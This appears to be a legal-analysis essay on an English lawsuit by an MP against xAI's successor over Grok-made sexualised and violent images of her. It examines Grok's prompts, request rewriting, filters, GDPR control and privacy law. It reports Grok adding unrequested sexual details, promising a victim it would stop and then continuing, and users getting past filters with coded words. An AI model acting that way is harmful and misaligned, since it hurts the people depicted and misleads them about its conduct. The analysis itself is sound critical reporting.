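The lines that Asato's lawyers quote seem to come from two different prompts. A GitHub user, pre63, posted an unofficial copy of Grok 4's instructions, *Safety Instructions*, last changed on 9 December 2025. It includes the instruction to "assume good intent" and the line about fictional sexual content with "dark or violent themes". The broader line, "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", appears in another unofficial copy, Mintlify's *Grok 4.1 Beta*. Mintlify dates that version to late 2024 or early 2025, which must be wrong, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) introduced Grok 4.1 as a new model on 17 November 2025.

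Much of the Grok 4 text helps Asato. xAI told the model to treat users as adults, not to moralise, and not to "enforce additional content policies". The twelve-entry list of forbidden activities includes child sexual abuse material, violent crime, phishing and illegal drugs, but not sexual pictures of real adults made without their consent. The list therefore gave the model no specific reason to refuse a request to put an MP in a bikini.

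SpaceXSI can answer that its opponents read "assume good intent" too broadly. The examples after that instruction concern whether "girl" means a child and whether an AI-made invoice is fraudulent. On this argument, xAI was telling the model how to handle ambiguous words, and a request about a named woman in a photograph is not ambiguous in that way. That seems a fair reading of the examples, but the instruction itself is general.

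The Grok 4.1 text also contains more limits than the quoted line suggests. The full sentence begins "If not specified", so other instructions could override the permission. Besides the rule against helping criminals, the top-ranking instructions barred Grok from giving "overly realistic or specific assistance" with crime in role play. Mintlify also lists a rule against generating images that promote hate speech or violence. SpaceXSI could cite that rule for both the swastika and the chloroform video, although Asato could ask why the rule didn't prevent either of them.

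In both copies, xAI told Grok to ask for confirmation when a user seemed to want a new image, but said it could edit an existing image if the user instructed it to. So Grok had to check before drawing an imaginary person but not before altering a photograph of a real one, though the second is more likely to hurt somebody. This difference may matter more than any of the lines about sex. xAI may have had an innocent reason for it, since a request to edit an attached picture is usually clear and a request for a new one may not be.

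It is much less certain that these texts governed the image tool on X. Both copies read like instructions for the chat assistant, not for the account that replied to posts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of the published collection, lists prompts for the assistant, a search feature, an explanation feature and the X bot, but none for an image tool. Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported in January that xAI had last updated its published safety rules two months earlier, so those rules were the current public version when users made the pictures of Asato.

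The published prompts may not have been the ones in use. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison looked for a line that xAI had blamed for antisemitic posts by Grok, and found that it was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Asato's lawyers will probably need the company to admit or disclose what Grok's X account was running on around 11 January.

### Rewriting the request

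Image models work better with detailed descriptions than with short ones, so developers often use a language model to expand what the user typed. xAI has documented this step for its API, which lets other companies' software use Grok. Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of xAI's guide from April 2025, states that "your prompt will be revised by a chat model" before it goes to the image model.

The guide's example starts with the five words "A cat in a tree". The chat model expanded them to 85 words, making the cat grey with green eyes and having it look straight at the viewer. It also added a thick branch, a suburban backyard and a gentle breeze ruffling the cat's fur. The user asked for none of these details, although most people would be happy with them.

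If a user typed "put her in a bikini" about a photograph of a woman, and the language model added a pose, a fabric and a figure, the user would have chosen only the bikini and the rest would have come from xAI's software. The API returns the revised wording to the developer. Someone who tagged Grok on X presumably saw only the finished picture, and so had no chance to object to what the model had added.

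The guide doesn't prove that this happened on X in January. It covers a different product and an older model, grok-2-image, and describes making pictures from text, not editing photographs. OpenCreator's *Grok Imagine*, a more recent page from a company that resells access, states that xAI's newer image model also returns a revised prompt. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, a developer page that the company updated on 17 November 2026, covers editing in some detail but does not mention rewriting prompts. Mintlify's copy is closer to what the public used. It says that Grok's chat assistant generated images from a "detailed text description", but that also concerns new images, not edits.

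Asato's account of the defence fills this gap better than any of the technical documents. If she is right that the company admits adding "its own graphic details", as Claims Journal reported, the cat example isn't needed to show that rewriting took place. We still wouldn't know which requests the company means or how graphic the details were. "Graphic" could describe a lifted skirt, or it could be Asato's word for lighting and camera angle.

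SpaceXSI can still reasonably reply that people who ask for a bikini, like people who ask for a cat in a tree, expect the software to fill in the details. No employee picked those details, and the language model generated them to suit the user. This reply works for details the user would have expected, but it is much weaker for a detail that changes what the picture is about.

### Where the source pictures came from

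When a user replied to a photograph, that photograph was the source. Developers using xAI's API similarly supply a picture, or a web address for one, and describe the change they want. The current version accepts up to five source pictures per edit.

Asato's statement that the company "pulled images from across the internet" could mean that Grok searched for pictures itself. The Grok 4 instructions that pre63 copied give Grok a tool for finding pictures on the web to illustrate answers, and also let it edit images. A system with both abilities could find a photograph of a named MP and then alter it. It is unknown whether Grok's X account ever did so.

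The chloroform video was based on a television interview that either the user or Grok selected. If the user attached a still from the interview, he chose it himself. But if he gave only Asato's name and Grok found the interview, xAI's software also chose which real moment of her life to use.

### What the image and video models add

Even an exact description leaves most of a picture unspecified. A prompt such as "a woman in a red bikini on a beach" doesn't specify the woman's expression, proportions or pose, so the image model fills these in from patterns in the pictures it trained on.

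Alex Georges runs AetherLab, which sells AI safety systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He told Belanger that even if every user meant well, a model would "still generate bad content on its own because of how it's trained". If pictures paired with an ordinary phrase in the training data tend to show revealing clothes, an ordinary request can produce a revealing picture. Georges admitted that he was making assumptions about xAI's system, which he has tested only from outside.

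xAI chose the training material, and there is some evidence about its attitude. In spring 2025 the company asked employees on its human data team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with profane content, including sexual material, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post. This suggests that xAI expected its models to deal with sex. It says little about what the image model learned to do to a photograph of a clothed woman.

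Video leaves even more to the model. In an example on xAI's developer page, a user animates a still picture of a waterfall by asking for the water to crash down and the camera to pull back slowly, and sets the length at 12 seconds. The model has to supply all the other movement. A user who asked for a menacing scene with Asato could easily have got actions that he never described.

The exaggerated breasts in the bikini pictures therefore have three possible explanations, and the finished picture looks the same in each case. The user may have asked for them, the language model may have added them when it revised the request, or the image model may have produced them from a plain description.

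### The filters

xAI could block a picture either by refusing the request or by checking the result. Its published documents from that winter are mostly about refusing requests. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, the day Musk shared his bikini picture, the company described its "most basic safeguard" as training and instructing its models to decline certain requests. These were requests that showed a clear intent to commit crimes posing "risks of severe harm to others".

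The Grok 4.1 model card, xAI's summary of its safety tests, describes a similar policy. xAI wanted the model to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing too many sensitive ones. It also used separate filters on incoming requests, and gave biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples of what the filters caught. The examples do not include sexual pictures of real adults, although xAI did not present the list as complete.

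The card reports that in ordinary chat, Grok 4.1 answered only 5 to 7 per cent of several thousand requests that broke xAI's policy. But this is almost no help in judging the pictures of Asato. If the policy allowed sexualised pictures of adults, the test would not have included requests for them. The card also concerns the web and mobile apps, reports no tests of image generation, and gives filter results only for biology and chemistry.

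The American class action alleges that xAI did not effectively use image classifiers, programs that review a picture before anyone sees it. Georges recommended a separate check of this kind because "you can't rely on the generator to self-police". SpaceXSI said in November that it now screens every request and every result, but this does not show that it did so in January.

Some independent experts are more sympathetic to the company. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy, said in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that effective safeguards are "really difficult" to build, because users find creative ways round them even when a platform acts in good faith. She also said she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. Her point better explains why safeguards fail against determined users than why Grok would comply with a one-line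 request.

### Who pressed the button

A user who tagged Grok in a thread chose to ask in public, knowing that Grok would probably post the image there. But the company had set up Grok's account to reply with the image rather than send it privately or hold it for approval.

The app, by contrast, has a "Share on X" option that, according to Offlimits, prepares a post containing the image, and the user has to click "Post" to publish it. The user is then publishing, under his own name, a picture that xAI's software made.

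This difference could matter for the chloroform video, because a user may have made it in Grok's app or on its website and posted it himself. If he did, Asato's point about publication from "an account it controls" would not apply to the worst item in her case, although her complaints about the video's creation would still apply. If Grok's account posted the video in a reply, her point about publication applies in full.

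Ashley St. Clair told PBS that Grok replied that she did not consent and that it would stop producing the images. It then produced more of them, and they became more explicit. The reply was text from a language model and evidently did not change any setting that governed the next user's request, which only the company could do.

### Evidence that Grok added what nobody requested

Asato's strongest example is the lifted clothing in the video, which no user requested, according to JURIST's account of her particulars. The allegation is specific enough that a judge could check it against the request. If the request was a public post, her lawyers may already have read it. They could not have seen a request made privately in the app, so in that case the allegation would be partly an inference.

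Other evidence is suggestive but weak. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported a user's post about Grok Imagine, the image and video generator xAI launched in August 2025. She wrote that she had chosen the "Spicy" setting and Grok had "undressed this AI model for me". She sounded surprised, which suggests that she had not asked for nudity. But she had chosen "Spicy", and the woman in the picture did not exist. PetaPixel noted that xAI seemed to apply some extra restrictions to real people.

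Offlimits goes further and alleges that Grok "itself makes suggestions to make images sexual". If that is right, some users may have acted on Grok's suggestions, which would make it harder to say that the idea was theirs. But the summons is one side's case, and it does not establish how often this happened or whether it happened in replies on X.

However, users asked for a lot of the worst content themselves. Belanger describes researchers who examined 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 prompts and found that more than half of the images of people sexualised women. They also found that some users had specified sexual details in their prompts, including in requests about children.

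Surveys like this cannot measure what Grok added unless the researchers match each picture with the request that produced it. A better test would use photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. Researchers would send the same plain requests many times, and people who did not know the purpose of the study would judge whether each result was more sexual or violent than the request. The researchers would also need to send requests with no sexual content, to see whether Grok sexualised women more often than men. No published study seems to have done this for the version of the tool that ran in January, which xAI has since changed.

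### "Spicy" mode and SpaceX's warning to investors

"Spicy" mode allowed partial adult nudity and sexually suggestive content, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). xAI's rules banned pornography that used real people's likenesses. The company therefore offered a tool for making sexual images and relied on that rule, and whatever filters it had, to keep real people out of them.

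SpaceXSI can argue that someone who turns on "Spicy" mode has asked for something sexual, even if he types nothing sexual. The company's October 2026 policy text, which ConductAtlas reproduces, warns that the service may contain sexual situations or violence depending on "which modes the user purposely selects". But xAI decided what the setting would do, and the user could not know exactly what he would get.

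The role of "Spicy" mode in Asato's case is unclear. Descriptions of it mostly concern Grok Imagine in the app and on the website, and a user who tagged Grok on X may never have had the option. If users made the pictures of her through replies, the mode may be evidence of the company's general attitude but not a cause of them.

In a filing for its planned share sale on 21 May, SpaceX told investors that the "Spicy" mode and another called "Unhinged" had looser guardrails and created heightened legal, regulatory and reputational risk, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. This is more useful to Asato than SpaceX's general warning in April about inquiries into sexualised images, because it connects the risk to features that the company designed. That makes it hard to call Grok a neutral tool.

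Particle.news also reports that SpaceX had reserved about $530 million for probable litigation losses, tied in part to complaints about non-consensual or sexualised images. Under American accounting rules, a company makes such a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can estimate it, so the reserve is stronger evidence of expected losses than a list of possible risks would be. "In part" could mean most of the money or very little of it. SpaceX disclosed the reserve before Asato sued, and making a reserve does not admit liability in any particular case.

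### What only the company's records could show

The dispute over the video could depend on a comparison of the user's request, the language model's rewritten request and the video itself. If the user asked for Asato's skirt to be lifted, her allegation is wrong. If the detail first appears in the rewritten request, xAI's language model added it. If it appears in neither text, the video model produced it.

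SpaceXSI's logs, if it kept them, should contain both texts and identify the source footage, the route the user took, any mode he selected, and the system prompt version that applied. A record of the filters' results would also help, because it would be much worse for the company if a filter flagged the video and let it through than if the filter missed it.

Running the same request again would be a poor substitute. Image and video models usually involve some randomness, so the same request can produce many different results, and the company has changed its models and filters since January. A new test might produce something harmless, which would be weak evidence of what Grok did then.

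Asato may also want records of other people's requests, because a pattern of added sexual detail would support her claim that the design was at fault. SpaceXSI could object that this would mean searching millions of requests and exposing other users' and victims' data. An anonymised random sample would address most of that objection and could show how often the rewriting step made a plain request more sexual, which nobody outside the company can currently measure.

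## Whether the user or the company is answerable in English law

Complete records of a Grok request would show only what the user typed and what xAI's software added. A judge would still have to decide who is legally responsible for the picture. For Asato's data protection claim, that depends on who was the controller of her data, and for her privacy claim, on whether the company itself misused her private information.

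### Purposes and means

Article 4(7) of the UK GDPR defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing" of personal data. The purposes are why the data is used, and the means are how it is used, including whose data, for how long and who sees it. A company that handles data only on someone else's instructions is a processor and has far fewer duties. A payroll firm is the usual example, because the employer decides to pay its staff and the firm only works out the wages.

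SpaceXSI's lawyers plead that the company "did not determine" what was in the prompts. They probably chose that verb because Article 4(7) uses it. But a prompt determines only some of the purposes and means of the processing.

Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of making a picture. If the purpose was to show Asato in a bikini, only the user had it. A judge could instead describe it as answering requests so that people would keep using Grok and paying for it, which was xAI's purpose. That broader description can't be enough by itself to make xAI a controller, because a payroll firm also wants to be paid and is still only a processor. Asato needs to show that xAI made decisions about her data that a mere contractor would have left to its customer.

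The company's own documents help Asato. The European privacy policy for its consumer service, which took effect in April 2025, named X.AI LLC as the controller for people in the UK and listed providing "Output in response to Input" among its purposes (xAI, 2025). The policy also explained how people who did not use the service could exercise their rights, so it covered more than customers' account details. By contrast, SpaceXSI's agreement with business customers who use its API describes the company as a processor that follows the customer's documented instructions (SpaceXSI, 2026).

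These labels don't bind a court, which looks at who really made the decisions. SpaceXSI could also argue that the policy, like its consumer terms, did not cover Grok on X. It would still have to explain why it described itself as a processor elsewhere but chose not to do so for consumers.

### Fan pages, Like buttons and search results

The leading cases on shared control come from the European Court of Justice. In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), a German training company had a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The company argued that Facebook alone was responsible for the visitors' data, which the company had never seen. The court held the two jointly responsible, because the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies and could choose criteria for the statistics, such as visitors'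 age or location. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

In that case a small organisation pointed at a technology company, whereas SpaceXSI points at its users, but the reasoning works in either direction.

Fashion ID (2019) is more useful to SpaceXSI. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's Like button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, since it gained publicity for its goods, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A judge therefore has to divide the processing into separate operations and decide who controlled each. Showing that xAI controlled one operation doesn't make it responsible for all of them, but SpaceXSI can still be responsible for other operations even if users controlled the prompts.

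An older ruling, Google Spain (2014), seems to answer the prompts argument more directly. A Spanish man wanted Google to remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from the results for his name. The court held that Google was the controller of the list of results, even though a newspaper had written the notices and strangers typed in his name. Typing an MP's name into a search box is a lot like typing it into a request to Grok. But Google compiled results for every search in a standard way, whereas a Grok user could describe the image he wanted in detail.

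These rulings all predate the end of 2020, so the High Court must normally follow them, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from them. The rulings interpreted an earlier directive, but the GDPR kept its definition of a controller almost unchanged.

### Russmedia and the false advert

The European Court of Justice went further on 2 December 2025, in a case about an advert on a Romanian marketplace site owned by Russmedia. An anonymous user had posted the advert in August 2018, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it soon after she complained, but other sites had already copied it (Orrick, *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?*, 2025).

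The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2025) describes the site's operator as a controller of the personal data in the advert, even though a user had placed it. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, explains that an operator may be a joint controller with the user, and that the legal exemptions for companies that host other people's content do not limit its GDPR duties. One reason for the ruling was that Russmedia published adverts for its own commercial purposes. Its terms let it copy, alter and pass on users' content, much as SpaceXSI's current consumer terms do.

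Asato's facts are stronger than those in Russmedia in one respect, because Grok made the pictures of her, whereas Russmedia's user wrote the advert and supplied the finished photographs. If a company can be a controller of the personal data in a sexual falsehood that it only displayed, it is difficult to see why it would escape responsibility for one that its own system produced. Her facts are weaker in another respect, because Russmedia ran the site where the advert appeared but xAI did not run X.

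Commentators disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling extends. A commentary on LexBlog urges caution about applying it widely, because the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and an online marketplace. Conventus Law finds little in the reasoning that limits it to adverts, and worries that platforms cannot realistically check so much content before publication. Even on the cautious reading, the chloroform video looks closer to the facts of Russmedia than a bikini picture does.

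*Russmedia* was decided after Brexit, so it does not bind English judges, and its practical consequences might deter them from following it. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) calls the ruling controversial, noting that the company could be liable even though it had met its duty to remove the advert once notified. However, Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* argues that the court combined established principles rather than inventing new ones. If that is right, a judge could find joint control under the older, binding cases without adopting the burdensome duty to screen everything in advance.

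### Who controlled each step

The table applies the controller test to the steps of a Grok request, assuming the tool on X worked roughly as the available evidence suggests.

| Step | Who set the purpose | Who set the means |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models | xAI | xAI |
| Asking for a picture of Asato | The user | The user, within the options xAI offered |
| Rewriting the request | The user for the basic idea, xAI for the added detail | xAI |
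| Making the picture | The user for that picture, xAI for the service | Mostly xAI |
| Filtering | xAI | xAI |
| Posting it as a Grok reply | Both | xAI, on X's network |
| Posting it from the user's account | The user | The user, on X's network |
| Keeping it online | The company, if it made the choice it pleads | The company and X |

The prompts argument is no defence to a complaint about training, because xAI had finished training the models before anyone asked for a picture of Asato. Its 2025 policy also listed training as a separate purpose, using public posts on X and other publicly available data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission treats training separately too. It opened an inquiry in 2025 into the use of public X posts to train Grok, and another in February 2026 into the sexualised images.

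But an argument based on training may not help Asato much. She would first have to show that xAI trained its models on her data. That is likely, since she is an MP with an X account and years of press photographs, but she would need evidence. Even then, the training may not have made the pictures any worse, because an image model trained without her data could still put her in a bikini if a user attached her photograph. SpaceXSI might also dispute whether UK law applies to training carried out in the United States, although Reuters reports no such argument.

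The two sides are closest on the generation of the pictures. Users chose whose face to alter, and regulators usually treat choosing whose data to use as one of the essential decisions a controller makes. xAI chose the models, the standing instructions and the limits. It had also improved the part of the system that mattered most to a victim. In July 2025 it introduced an image model that was better at preserving a real person's face in an edited picture, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on Grok's sexualised deepfakes.

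xAI made much the same argument to the Canadian commissioner as SpaceXSI now makes in London. It submitted that the user who entered the prompt was the one who collected, used or disclosed the information. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Canadian law has a different test, so the finding is of limited help to an English judge, but the reasoning addresses the same facts.

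SpaceXSI's better argument on generation may be that xAI acted as the user's processor, carrying out an instruction as a print shop might. The main obstacle is the rewriting. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding purposes and means for itself counts as a controller of that processing. Sharpening a customer's photograph is consistent with being a processor, but adding a gang of attackers goes beyond the customer's instructions. So if Asato is right about what Grok added to the video, the processor argument is weakest for the video, the worst item in the case. It is much stronger for a bikini picture that matches the request.

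Responsibility for publication depends on which account posted the picture. xAI operated the @Grok account and told the Canadian commissioner that "in many ways" it was "like any other user account on X". That comparison does not help its defence in England. Wirtschaftsakademie was responsible for visitors' data because it ran a page on another company's network, although it had not seen that data. A company whose account posts an altered photograph of an MP has a more direct role. If a user took the picture from Grok's app and posted it under his own name, xAI has a good argument that it did not control that step.

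SpaceXSI could also argue that X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that controls European users' data on X, was the controller of anything published on X. The Data Protection Commission (2026) directed its inquiry into the images at XIUC, not xAI. But XIUC could be a joint controller with xAI, just as Facebook was with the owner of the fan page.

Keeping a picture online is a further act of processing. The argument about prompts does not apply to it, because SpaceXSI pleads that it made that choice itself.

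### The user, the company or both

If a judge found that users alone controlled the processing, most of Asato's data protection claim would fail. She could still sue SpaceXSI as a processor, but only for breaching a processor's own duties or acting outside the users' instructions. Otherwise she would have to sue the users, many of whom may be anonymous, and she might first need a court order to identify them.

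The UK GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. Posting on the open internet falls outside that exemption, as the European Court of Justice held in 2003, but making a picture in a private app and showing it to nobody may well fall within it. In that case, if the user were the only possible controller, nobody would have any duty to the woman in the picture. Under the GDPR's introductory text, however, the law still covers companies that provide the means for such personal activities. The passage mentions processors as well as controllers, so it does not establish that such a company is a controller, but it makes it harder for a company to rely on its customers' exemption.

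A finding that the company alone was the controller would help Asato, but it is the hardest finding to justify for the individual pictures, because someone chose her as the subject and in most cases presumably described what they wanted. It would be a natural finding for training, and perhaps for the details in the video if no user asked for them.

Joint control seems the most likely result for the making of the pictures and for Grok's replies. That would weaken Asato's position very little. Under Article 82, each controller involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage must pay for all of it, and can then recover a share from the others. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Asato could therefore claim the full amount from SpaceXSI and leave it to pursue the users under its terms of service.

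Being a controller is not itself a breach. But the company's other arguments about the chloroform video look so weak that whether it was a controller may decide that part of the case.

### Design and Article 25

Under Article 25, poor design is itself a breach. A judge could therefore fault the decision to launch image editing without a block on sexualised pictures of real people, and Asato would not have to prove that anyone at xAI wanted a picture of her.

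The GDPR's introductory text says only that companies that make products but are not controllers "should be encouraged" to think about data protection, which is not an obligation. If xAI had sold Grok as a program that ran entirely on users' own computers, Article 25 would probably not have applied to the pictures they made with it, even though the same careless design could do the same harm. Asato's public argument that developers must answer for their designs is therefore broader than the law she relies on, and she has to connect the design to processing that xAI controlled.

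The connection is straightforward if xAI jointly controlled the making or posting of the pictures, but less so if the judge finds that xAI controlled only the training. SpaceXSI could then argue that Article 25 required it to guard against the risks of training, such as a model revealing private facts it had memorised, not against what users did later. Asato could reply that xAI trained the model to alter pictures for users, so misuse of that ability was also a risk of the training. There seems to be no English decision on the point.

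Russmedia would strengthen her case. According to a commentary on Mondaq, an operator must design its service to prevent unlawful publication where sensitive data is involved. The European court expected the marketplace to check whether the person placing such an advert was the person shown in it and, if not, to refuse the advert without her explicit consent. A similar check on Grok would have stopped a stranger from sexualising Asato, however he worded his request. But a bikini picture may not count as sensitive data, and an English judge could think a consent check for every edited photograph excessive. Asato doesn't need to argue for that check, since she argues that other chatbots refused such requests, and Grok could have been designed to do the same.

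SpaceXSI can also argue that users got around its safeguards. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had used innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" to get sexualised images. That would be a fair answer only if the request was disguised.

### The Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has published general AI guidance that lists decisions likely to make an organisation a controller of an AI system. The guidance does not bind the courts, but judges often find it useful. The listed decisions include where the training data comes from, what the model is meant to produce, and how to test and update it. Grok's users made none of these decisions. However, the ICO wrote the list mainly with systems that predict or classify things in mind, such as credit scoring, where there is no equivalent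 of a user asking for a particular picture.

In 2024 the ICO consulted on generative AI. It suggested that companies that develop models and organisations that build services on them would often be joint controllers, because a developer that keeps its model closed still decides a great deal about how the model works. xAI both developed the model and built the services for Grok's app and the @Grok account, so it cannot pass responsibility to another business in between. SpaceXSI's argument depends on the position of a member of the public who types a request, which the consultation left unsettled.

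The ICO also opened formal investigations into XIUC and X.AI LLC over Grok itself on 3 February 2026, having asked both companies for urgent information in January. The ICO (2026) said it would examine their legal bases, "technical design choices" and safeguards, and how people's data had been used to make intimate images. It referred to the duties of controllers "developing or deploying" AI, which suggests it does not see development as outside the law. But it said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach, and it does not seem to have published any findings since.

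The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It would consider the companies' responses before making a final decision. A finding against X.AI would help Asato, especially on technical matters that she can't investigate herself, but the High Court would still have to reach its own conclusion. A decision by the ICO to take no action would not defeat her claim.

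More recently, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). He was talking about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, not about image tools or Grok.

### The company's own misuse of private information

The privacy claim has no equivalent of a controller, and Article 25 does not apply to it. Asato must show that the company itself misused her private information. In Lloyd v Google (2021), Lord Leggatt explained in the Supreme Court that this wrong involves strict liability for deliberate acts, not for carelessness. Computer Weekly is therefore misleading when it calls the wrong "akin to negligence".

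In a High Court case decided earlier that year, Darren Warren sued DSG Retail, the company behind Currys, for misuse of private information after hackers stole its customers' data, including his. The judge rejected that part of his claim because misuse requires a positive act, and the company had at most failed to keep the hackers out. Asato's complaint that xAI left out a safeguard therefore fits data protection law much better than it fits the privacy claim, and SpaceXSI may argue that she is trying to treat a failure to prevent misuse by users as misuse by the company.

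But Grok altered Asato's photograph and, if its account posted the picture, showed the result to the public, whereas DSG's computers merely let hackers in. SpaceXSI would reply that no employee decided to publish anything about Asato, so the company performed no deliberate act towards her.

That reply has a decent precedent in Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), where Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of an allegedly libellous extract in its search results. He reasoned that the user had typed the search terms, the software had responded automatically, and Google had only facilitated the result. The prompts argument is more convincing here than in data protection law, where the European court held Google responsible for its search results in 2014.

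However, Google's software copied words that somebody else had written on another website, while Grok's software made a new picture and the company had given Grok an account on which to publish it. Someone who sets up an account to post automatically has chosen to publish whatever it produces, even if he never sees the posts. On that view, posting from the company's account probably makes the publication the company's own. To win the claim, Asato would still need a reasonable expectation of privacy in the picture.

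The company is in a better position if a user made the picture privately and posted it himself. The company would then have created the picture and given it to one person. English courts have found that obtaining or copying private information can be wrongful even without publication, but the photographs that users gave Grok were presumably already public. Asato would therefore have to argue that making the sexualised version was itself a misuse of private information, which is harder than suing over a public post.

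Leaving a picture up after a complaint can also make a company responsible. In 2016 the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland held Facebook liable for misuse of private information over a user's posts about a convicted sex offender, but only for a short period after it had enough information to know that the posts were unlawful. Before then it was protected by an exemption for companies that host what users provide. SpaceXSI would struggle to use that exemption for Grok's replies, because Grok provided the pictures in response to users' requests. For pictures that users posted themselves, the exemption would more naturally protect X.

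If the judge decided that only users had misused her information, Asato could try to make the company liable for helping them. Reuters does not report that she has pleaded this, and it would be difficult. In CBS Songs v Amstrad (1988), record companies sued Amstrad because its twin cassette decks made it easy to copy tapes at home. The House of Lords held that Amstrad was not responsible for its customers' illegal copying, even though it must have known that many of them would do it. In Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed (2024), the Supreme Court held that someone who helps another person commit a wrong is liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful.

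SpaceXSI can fairly say that nobody at xAI knew about a particular request for a picture of Asato until someone reported it. But by its own account, xAI had known since 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent, two weeks before they targeted her. Amstrad also could not control a cassette deck once a customer had bought it, whereas xAI's own systems handled each request and could have refused it. That difference matters to both halves of the claim.

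## How other courts and lawmakers have divided responsibility

Stability AI, a London company, told the High Court in 2025 that its users made the output, as SpaceXSI now argues. It lost on that point but won most of the case.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the generator's pictures carried a version of Getty's watermark because its training data included watermarked photographs. Getty argued that this infringed its trade marks, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025.

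A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark itself, which European case law says requires "active behaviour" and some control over the use. Stability relied on earlier rulings that Google did not use the trade marks advertisers chose as search keywords, that eBay did not use those in its sellers' listings, and that Amazon did not use one on perfume it stored for another seller. Stability's barrister said the user was completely in control of the model, but accepted when the judge questioned him that this was an overstatement.

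The judge accepted the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Farid, who said that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Farid contrasted this with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. Someone using an image generator does not choose its training data or its filters.

The judge concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over the watermarks. It had decided which versions to release, and it had chosen the training data for the later ones. It also filtered pictures that people made through its own website, and she thought it had more control there than over downloaded copies of the model. Grok ran on xAI's systems, so it is more like the website. Stability's terms stated that users were responsible for their pictures, but the judge held that this would not show Stability lacked control. SpaceXSI's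 October terms contain a similar statement.

The Getty ruling helps Asato much more with the chloroform video than with the bikini pictures. The judge relied on the fact that nobody asks for a watermark. She saw a "very obvious distinction" between watermarks, which can appear when the user doesn't want them, and pornography or violent images. Getty's own barrister had told the Court of Appeal that the users who prompt a model for child abuse images commit the offence, rather than Stability, and the judge accepted this. SpaceXSI can cite those passages for every picture that matches what the user requested. But if Asato is right that nobody asked for her clothing to be pulled up, that detail is in the same position as the watermark.

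The legal tests also differ, since a trade mark judge considers what an average consumer would make of the mark, whereas data protection law depends on who was the controller. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), Getty welcomed the judgment as confirming that the provider, not the user, is responsible for such marks. That is fair for watermarks, but the judge decided only that the user was not wholly responsible for the output more generally, which would be consistent with joint control.

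The trial also produced evidence that could help Asato under Article 25, the duty to build in data protection. A Stability witness described a filter that stopped the company's platform from making photorealistic likenesses of well-known public figures by scanning prompts for celebrities' names and changing the prompts where necessary. So at least one of xAI's competitors had such a filter before January 2026. It might have caught a request that named Asato, if its list of names included backbench MPs, but not one from a user who attached her photograph without naming her.

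Stability won on copyright. Getty had abandoned its main copyright claims by the end of the trial, and the judge dismissed the remaining claim, that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Popple and Acton (2026) call the trade mark findings in Getty's favour "limited and historic".

In a second judgment on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings because Stability's grounds had "no real prospect of success". Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Since that appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", it should not affect the findings about control. Those findings do not bind the judge in Asato's case, but High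 Court judges usually follow one another unless they have a good reason not to.

### OpenAI's song lyrics and Google's summaries

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court rejected a similar argument from OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT could reproduce German song lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI argued that the lyrics could not appear without a user's input, according to Euronews (2025). The court found OpenAI liable under German copyright law and stated that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this".

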